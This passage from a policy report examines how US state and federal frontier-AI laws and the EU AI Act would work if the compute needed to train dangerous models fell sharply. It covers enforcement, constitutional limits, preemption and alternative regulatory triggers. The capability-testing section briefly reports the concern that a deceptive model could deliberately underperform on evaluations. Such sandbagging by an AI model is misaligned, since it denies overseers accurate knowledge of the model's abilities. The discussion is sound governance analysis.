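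Lowering the compute threshold alone would not make New York's penalties apply to small developers. A start-up that trained a model with 10^22 FLOP would become a frontier developer with basic reporting duties, but the penalties in Section 1427 apply only to large frontier developers. The start-up would face no fine under the act for ignoring its duties unless the legislature also changed the penalty section or the revenue test for large frontier developers.

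### What weakens when a run costs $5,000

A run of 10^26 FLOP is relatively easy to detect because it takes tens of millions of chip-hours, and so involves a large data centre, big contracts and many employees. Pilz and colleagues recommend monitoring the largest computing clusters for this reason. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs only one eight-chip server and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary computing.

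New York also relies on insiders. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes the attorney general's request for confidential reports from workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. This can work at a company with hundreds of staff, but someone who trains a model alone has no colleagues to report them. The state would often learn of the model only after its release or misuse.

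The state would then have to prove how much compute the developer had used. With a large company, it could use invoices, logs and witnesses as evidence. But a person who owns the server can delete the logs and claim that the run took 9 × 10^20 FLOP, just under the new threshold. Outside estimates of training compute are often too rough to disprove that.

New York's disclosure statement covers a developer's offices, owners and contacts, which a company can hardly conceal from a state where it does business. Someone who uploads a model under a false name gives the state none of this information. Even if investigators identify the person, a $1 million fine has little effect on someone who cannot pay it. The fine may still deter a start-up that hopes to raise money or be acquired.

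The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the location of a developer's headquarters does not alone determine whether the law applies. As written, the law could therefore cover a model from Texas or France that someone runs in New York.

A court also needs jurisdiction over the developer. The US Constitution generally requires an out-of-state defendant to have deliberately done business in the state or directed conduct at it. Someone who posts a free model on a public website may have done neither. If New York won a judgment, courts in other American states might help collect it, but foreign courts usually refuse to collect penalties owed to another government. Leading companies have assets and customers in New York, so the state rarely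 needs that help today.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it for everyone at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters, or weights, spreads its capabilities irreversibly. Anyone can copy the file, so a later order against the developer does not affect the copies. A small developer who cannot afford to serve many users may find it easier to publish the weights than to run a service. Even if the state removed every copy, cheap training would let someone train an equivalent model from scratch.

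### What a state could still control

A state would still have power over companies that sell AI products to its residents. Many developers with small training budgets would still want customers, and a business that takes payments in New York can be identified and has assets to lose. With suitable penalties, a lower threshold could therefore bind most commercial start-ups. It would do much less to restrain anonymous developers and people who intend to misuse a model, who may be the greater danger.

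General laws apply regardless of training compute. Legal 500 reports that numerous states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and that a few have taken or considered action over AI agents that intruded on other people's websites. The states have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Mondaq's account of the whistleblower alert lists other powers that New York's attorney general could use, including the state's data security law and civil claims under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A state can enforce these laws even against a developer below every threshold, but usually only once there is harm or other unlawful conduct.

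Pilz and colleagues accept that regulating the creation of dangerous models becomes harder as those models need less compute. They suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. Someone whose model can describe a pathogen must still make the pathogen. Physical controls are less useful against cyberattacks, which may need only a computer and a network connection.

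Pilz and colleagues think monitoring and defence might both be inadequate if individuals could cause great harm with these models, or if the models were inherently uncontrollable. They raise the possibility of moratoria on particular areas of research. A moratorium might prevent the discovery of a very cheap training method, but it would be hard to enforce once the method was public.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

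Even a state that could find every developer would face constitutional limits. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this power a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. States generally may not favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, courts can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

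The most relevant recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork eaten in California came from other states. The Court rejected an almost automatic rule against state laws that affect how people do business in other states. By analogy, a state has a good argument that it may set conditions for AI models sold to its residents, wherever the developer trained them.

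The decision also distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside a state by people with no connection to it. A New York rule would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if it applied to a Texan who trained a model at home and never offered it in New York. A state law therefore has the strongest constitutional basis when it applies to a sale or deployment in the state, where enforcement is also most practical.

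A much lower threshold could invite new legal challenges to a state law. Thousands of small developers might have to learn and follow the rules of several states, which would increase the burden that courts weigh under *Pike*. A state could answer that preventing mass casualties is a very large benefit, though a challenger might reply that the law provides little of that benefit if the state cannot enforce it. A university outside New York that trained a model with 10^22 FLOP might also argue that New York's exemption for academic research at in-state colleges is discriminatory.

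### Executive pressure without preemption

Federal preemption would limit the states more directly. Congress can displace state law by passing a statute, while an agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the three frontier laws.

The Trump administration has also used an executive order against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* says that the task force's grounds would include interstate commerce and First Amendment free speech protections.

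The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. But by May, the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

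In March the White House asked Congress to act on its proposal that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but should keep general laws against fraud and other harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Political pressure can stop a state law even without preemption. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have used the same 10^26 threshold as the three existing laws. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate.

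### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal to preempt state laws on catastrophic risk is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It defines a frontier model much as the state laws do, but it defines a large frontier developer as one that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

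The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws it targets. Lawyers might disagree about whether the word "new" leaves existing duties in place. But an amendment extending those duties to much smaller models, after a sudden drop in the compute needed for a given capability, would count as new on almost any reading.

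The bill's duties apply only above 10^26 FLOP, but its preemption section has no compute threshold and covers state rules for anyone who builds or trains an AI model. A state therefore could not require a catastrophic-risk report from the developer of a 10^22 FLOP model, and the federal law would not require one either. The Commerce Department could not extend the federal duties to that developer, because the bill lets it raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold, even though those advances are a reason to lower it.

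States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors and control over government purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they are not mainly about developer disclosures, audits or incident reports.

Obernolte and Trahan had earlier released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on how developers build AI models, and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to a three-year limit on state action, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

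Fiefia made the remark on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He wanted states to keep control over matters such as fraud and children's safety but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and may drive some out of a state. This objection would be stronger if a lower threshold covered people who had spent only $5,000 on training. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

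### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it preempts only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

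Trahan's approach would set a federal minimum, so a state that lowered its threshold to cover cheap models would have a good case that its law was stricter and should stand. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This could be hard to judge if, for example, the law covered more developers but required less of each.

A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that if President Trump vetoed it, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Even if every Democrat voted to override, that would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard. Supporters could also attach AI provisions to a bill that a president would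 find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

The Democratic majority makes the July version of preemption less likely to pass, and the veto is an obstacle to Trahan's new version. The state laws will therefore probably stay in force for some time unless a court strikes them down or the parties compromise.

### What a federal law could reach

Unlike a state, Congress can regulate interstate commerce directly, so the dormant Commerce Clause does not limit it. Federal investigators can also work in every state. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how much further a federal law could go than New York's does.

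| | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be fined for failing to report an incident | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Penalty for a large developer that does not register | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| Power to halt a dangerous frontier model | No express power | Emergency orders, with prison for wilful violations |
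| Who could lower the compute threshold | The legislature | Congress |

The bill would still let state attorneys general who opt in receive incident reports and sue for the federal penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority.

The clearest addition is emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless an order stated otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unlike the state laws, to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs.

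An emergency order would still have to begin with a model trained above 10^26 FLOP. If someone trained an equally dangerous model from scratch with 10^22 FLOP, the Secretary could not use this power against it. Congress could remove that threshold, but federal investigators would still struggle to find a single server, and no order could recall copies of the weights from people around the world.

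To reach developers abroad, the federal government could ask other governments to cooperate in criminal investigations, extradite suspects or sign a treaty. A state can ask foreign officials to cooperate, but the Constitution does not allow it to make treaties.

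## Other legal triggers and how they fare when training is cheap

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all use the number of training operations to determine which developers they cover. A legislature could instead update the threshold regularly, base coverage on a company's spending or a model's abilities, or write rules that apply no matter who trained the model. The options least weakened by cheaper training tend to require more expertise from officials or to take effect only once someone is already using the model.

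### The dispute over compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that the burden of a rule should match the quality of the measure that triggers it. In their view, a developer that crosses a compute threshold should face fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should decide whether it must take expensive precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency already handles pollution this way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

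*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives officials a reason to examine the largest models first. New abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, so developers may not be able to predict what a larger model will do. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but arithmetic scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer earns nothing. The article argues that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

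*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asks whether passing a certain amount of compute changes a model's risk at all. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model company Cohere, also argues that more training compute does not necessarily increase risk. Nobody has shown that anything in particular happens at 10^26 FLOP, a figure lawmakers picked to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the use of a threshold as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same defence, proposing that compute should determine which models are evaluated, and the evaluations should determine the rules for releasing them.

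Critics also point out that small systems do harm. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* cites low-compute algorithms in education and government. This is a good argument against basing every AI rule on compute. Heim and Koessler also oppose doing so, and want rules on discrimination, privacy and copyright to apply regardless of a model's training compute.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House, made an economic argument against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American banking law regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow even if growth brings more regulation. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that companies already want to cut, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example is a Cohere model that came out a year after the original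 GPT-4 and outperformed it with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

Ball then describes a dilemma. If lawmakers keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same abilities below it. If lawmakers leave it at 10^26, cheaper chips will eventually bring much of the industry under supervision. The second problem has developed slowly, since Epoch AI's median projection was only about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027. The first problem is more serious. A threshold still covers the leading companies, because they have mostly put their savings into larger training runs, and a legal duty lets the government check their claims about testing, but the threshold misses companies that copy their models cheaply.

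In *Beyond FLOPs*, written for a Harvard technology law journal, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers have an incentive to stop training just short of the threshold, which might leave errors and biases in a model that more training would have removed. This seems unlikely to be common under the current state laws, because they mostly require disclosures, which cost little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. The worry would be more realistic after a sudden drop in training costs, when a developer would give up little by staying below the threshold.

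### Compute outside the main training run

Early compute thresholds were based on the assumption that one training run produced most of a model's ability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, co-authored by writers at a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains why total training compute is becoming less informative about a model's ability.

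Some training operations add more ability than others. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest MATH problems, partly through longer thinking. Epoch AI estimates that the small amount of extra training compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training. A law that adds up all training operations counts those in pre-training and those in later training equally.

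Developers also spend compute on work that a model's training total can leave out, such as training a teacher model for distillation or a reward model, which scores a second model's answers during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it. The EU AI Act counts compute spent on synthetic data, but the US executive order of 2023, since revoked, did not. Epoch AI notes that regulators could simply revise the threshold from time to time if better pre-training were the only change. But researchers don't know how these newer uses of compute combine to raise ability, so even a well-chosen total may identify the wrong models.

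*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists cases in which the count of training operations is unclear. A run may fail and restart from an earlier point, so that the developer does some of the work twice. A model may keep learning from its users after release, which could make every operation it performs count as training. In the most relevant case, a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, which the company uses to train a new model below the threshold. A law could treat the new model as covered because of its origin, but officials would then have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the first model and how much to human researchers.

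A released model can perform better when users give it tools or more compute per answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that using ten times more compute per answer can improve performance by the same amount as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. If the gains continued over four tenfold increases, using 10,000 times more compute per answer would be equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times more pre-training compute. In Ord's example, which falls within that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27.

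At that rate, a one-cent answer would cost $100. Few businesses would pay this for routine work, but someone who needed only a handful of answers for an attack might. Current techniques often stop helping after a few tenfold increases, and they also improve larger models. Ord therefore wants to keep compute thresholds but change them. One option is to cover any model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above about 10^24 that developers have trained to think at length. This would close part of the gap but make the rule more complicated. After a 10,000x drop in training compute, a 10^22 FLOP model would still be a hundred times below the lower threshold.

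### A threshold revised on a schedule

The smallest change to existing law would be to let officials lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. To keep covering the same capability, they would divide the threshold each year by that year's efficiency gain. Between revisions, the figure would be out of date by

error = *g*^(years between revisions + years needed to act)

where *g* is the yearly gain. With annual reviews and six months to make each change, the error just before a change takes effect would be about 5x if efficiency improves 3x a year, and 32x if it improves 10x. Heim and Koessler suggested a review at least every couple of months. If each change then took one month, the error would stay below 2x in both cases. Officials could also begin with a lower threshold to allow for the delay.

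An agency could in principle update a threshold quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress let an agency put a new threshold into force before collecting public comments. It also cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when a statute set a fixed interval. Congress would have to make the agency's authority explicit, however. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that, under recent Supreme Court doctrine, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a question of major importance.

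Some researchers would index the threshold to algorithmic progress instead of revising it. A law could refer to 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level" effective compute, much as a tax law can refer to dollars of a particular year. But economists measure inflation far more precisely than anyone measures algorithmic progress. Ho's 80 percent interval for the yearly gain runs from 2x to 50x. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 if the gain were 2x a year, and to 8 × 10^20 if it were 50x. Companies near the line would have strong reason to challenge the calculation in court.

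Officials may also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as the fastest the threshold might need to fall. If defences improve, or if models of a certain size prove harmless, the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. A lower threshold also covers more small developers and makes supervision more expensive.

If the compute needed to train a model suddenly fell 10,000-fold, officials would first need to learn of the new method, which its discoverer might keep secret. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 FLOP would then cover models made with the new method, but also many weak models made with old ones. GPT-3, from 2020, was above that level. Setting several thresholds with different duties would ease the burden. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI that requires notice of certain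 deals involving models above 10^23 FLOP and prohibits certain deals involving models above 10^25. But even a light duty at 10^22 FLOP would depend on people with a single server reporting themselves.

A state can adopt a revised threshold on its own, either by statute or by giving an agency the power to change it. California considered giving an agency that power but dropped the idea from SB 53.

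### A threshold relative to the largest run

A threshold could also move automatically with the largest training run. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of covered developers small without requiring an estimate of algorithmic progress, but regulators would need reliable figures for the largest runs, which companies often keep secret.

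This design suits a regulator who cares about new and unknown abilities. It works poorly for a known danger, because the threshold rises while the compute needed to produce that danger falls. Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, the largest runs keep growing 5x a year, and the relative threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long the threshold would keep covering newly trained models with the same abilities as that first 10^27 FLOP model.

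| Threshold | Efficiency gain of 3x a year | Efficiency gain of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10 months | 7 months |

After a 10,000x drop, the rule's effect would depend on what the leaders did next. If they used the new method in runs of 10^27 FLOP to build far better models, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and miss everyone training at 10^22. If they cut their largest runs to 10^23 FLOP, the threshold would fall to 10^22 without any action by lawmakers, but only if it were based on recent runs, such as those of the past year. A threshold based on the largest run ever would never fall. The first outcome is more likely because the leaders tend to use efficiency gains to build better models.

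A state could write such a rule on its own, using published estimates or company filings. But one very large training run by a company in another state or country would raise the threshold for everyone, including developers whose models were no safer than before.

### Spending by the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on a company's spending rather than on individual models. Their sample law defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. They argue that a fixed sum would need fewer revisions than a compute threshold because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models.

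Once the law covered a company, the company's duties could extend to everything it did. It might have to report regularly on major new abilities in any model it was training, storing or using, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. The law could also require the company to protect its research secrets and screen employees for sabotage risk. These safeguards matter a great deal if training could suddenly become cheap, because a method that cut training compute 10,000-fold might be the most dangerous thing a company owned. A law that regulates only finished models would not require the company to guard that method.

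The trigger has its own drawbacks. Officials would have to decide which salaries, experiments and chip purchases count as general-purpose AI research. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion by so few well-known companies would be obvious.

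If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year, a spending trigger would still cover a leading company that released a flagship model trained with less compute than its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Final training runs are only a small part of leading companies' research budgets, so cheaper runs would not quickly bring their spending below the threshold. The trigger would still not cover a smaller company that matched last year's best model for a few million dollars.

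After a 10,000x drop, the large laboratory's 10^22 FLOP model would be covered, which closes the widest gap in the state laws, but the start-up and the university group would still have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread widely, entity-based rules would still be necessary for the leading companies but might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. A spending limit low enough to include a $5,000 run would cover almost anyone with a server.

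States could adopt a spending trigger without Congress unless a federal law such as the July version of the FRONTIER Act displaced it. They could also make a smaller change by adopting a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which one large training run brings a company under the law and the duties then apply to all its risky activities. California's whistleblower protections already work in a similar way, extending to a frontier developer's smaller models. Applying the same wording to safety frameworks and incident reports would cover a large laboratory's cheap models, but not developers that had never crossed 10^26 FLOP.

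### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures directly whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon. Evaluators use benchmarks and red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for particular abilities. The law would apply to models that perform above a chosen level. Because that level is not defined by training compute, an efficiency gain of 3x, 10x or 10,000x leaves it unchanged.

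Testing is difficult because evaluators can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and a better prompt or further training may bring out an ability that earlier testers missed. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could choose favourable tests or make its model underperform on purpose, and that a deceptive model could even do this itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it.

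A capability test requires a finished model, so the most common proposal is to use compute to decide in advance which models must be tested. Ord also proposes that evaluators assume users will spend heavily on each answer.

If efficiency improves slowly, this combination works as long as officials keep lowering the compute filter. If the compute needed for training dropped suddenly, most of the dangerous models would fall below the filter and go untested. Without the filter, everyone who trained a general-purpose model would have to test it, and a competent test for help with biological weapons would probably cost more than a $5,000 training run. Officials could instead test models that anyone can download or that attract many users. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a criterion, and the EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly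 users. Neither approach would find a model that its developer used privately.

States have the legal power to require capability tests, but few have the specialists to run them. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons test is also secret and held by the federal government.

### Official designation

The EU AI Act combines a compute threshold with a decision by officials. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

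The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act lists criteria that include the quality of the training data, the number of parameters, performance on tests, and reach. It presumes a large impact on the EU market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can also change the compute threshold to reflect better algorithms, without a new act of the European Parliament.

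With efficiency gains of 3x to 10x a year, the presumption weakens as quickly as any fixed threshold, although its 10^25 threshold lasts one to two years longer than one of 10^26. The Commission can compensate by designating models individually. Even after a 10,000x drop in the compute needed, it could designate a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, which no state official in California, New York or Illinois can do. It would first have to know the model existed and gather enough evidence to justify the decision, which is feasible for a popular product but hardly for thousands of obscure ones. Ord notes that the Act's oversight begins only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally without the Commission's knowledge.

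The United States chose a looser form of designation in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets no compute threshold. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

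Cheaper training would not affect a test of cyber abilities, so the definition could cover a 10^22 FLOP model. But a voluntary scheme depends on developers coming forward. A large company that wants good relations with the government may do so, but an anonymous developer has little reason to. A cyber test could also miss a model that is dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking.

Discretion also makes the law harder to predict. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, though critical of FLOP thresholds, want clear criteria because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether they were covered. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". A classified threshold makes the law even less predictable because a small developer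 cannot check in advance whether its model meets it.

A state legislature could let an agency designate models, with published criteria and a right of appeal, but it could not easily reproduce the federal scheme, which relies on classified tests and help from intelligence agencies.

### Rules for users and cloud providers

Other rules apply to whoever puts a model to use. A Colorado law passed in 2024 defined a "high-risk" system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Texas and Utah have also regulated particular uses. The duties under these laws are the same whether a model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks rules on domestic use are broadly feasible but rules on frontier development are much harder, partly because governments cannot easily verify compliance.

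Rules on use burden a much larger group. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems affecting access to employment and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also do little about models that deceive their users, since a small business can't detect a fault that arose in training, or about people planning attacks, who will not file impact assessments.

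States have adopted these rules on their own, though they face federal opposition. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law.

Cloud companies are another possible point of control, because most developers rent chips from them. Providers could estimate training compute from the chip-hours they already record for billing. The 2023 executive order would have made American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, which left the proposed rules in doubt.

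As training steadily becomes more efficient, regulators could lower the size of the job that compute providers must report. But if a training run came to need 10,000 times less compute, a provider could no longer distinguish it from ordinary business. Providers might still notice someone running thousands of copies of a model, because that takes many chips however little compute the training used. A state could impose reporting duties on data centres within its borders, but customers could rent chips elsewhere. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that providers could also move to places with weaker rules.

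### Liability and resilience

Liability law makes a developer pay for harm it should have prevented. It is mostly state law, and it can apply to a model of any size. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against mass casualties and similar disasters. It would also have let the attorney general seek damages. A state could impose a similar duty without a compute threshold.

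In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts might use training compute as one sign of how much harm a model could foreseeably do. That would be reasonable while ability and compute rise together. But after a sudden drop in the compute needed for a given ability, it could mislead a court into treating a very capable 10^22 FLOP model as harmless. Test results and warnings from other researchers would then be better evidence.

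Liability, like a fine, does little to deter someone who could not pay. Courts also need to decide who is responsible when a customer misuses a model. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a partial answer proposed by Ball, in which government-licensed private organisations would set safety standards for developers. A developer who published a model anonymously would have little reason to join the scheme.

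The remaining option is to make attacks harder to carry out, whatever model the attacker has. Pilz and colleagues suggest DNA screening, for example. A supplier of synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse or report a suspicious request. Cheaper training doesn't weaken these checks directly, though it could lead more people to try to get past them. A more capable model might also help a customer design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble the known ones, so suppliers would have to keep improving their screening.

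A state can require suppliers within its borders to screen and its public universities to buy only from suppliers that screen. A customer elsewhere could still use a supplier in a place without such rules, so a national or international requirement would work much better.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also call for massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if powerful models spread widely. They expect much of the defence to rely on frontier models, which could, for example, find flaws in a hospital's software before an attacker does. Defenders would have to find the flaws and install the fixes before the cheap training method spread. A state can begin this work on its own water systems, hospitals and government networks without asking Congress or identifying any developer.
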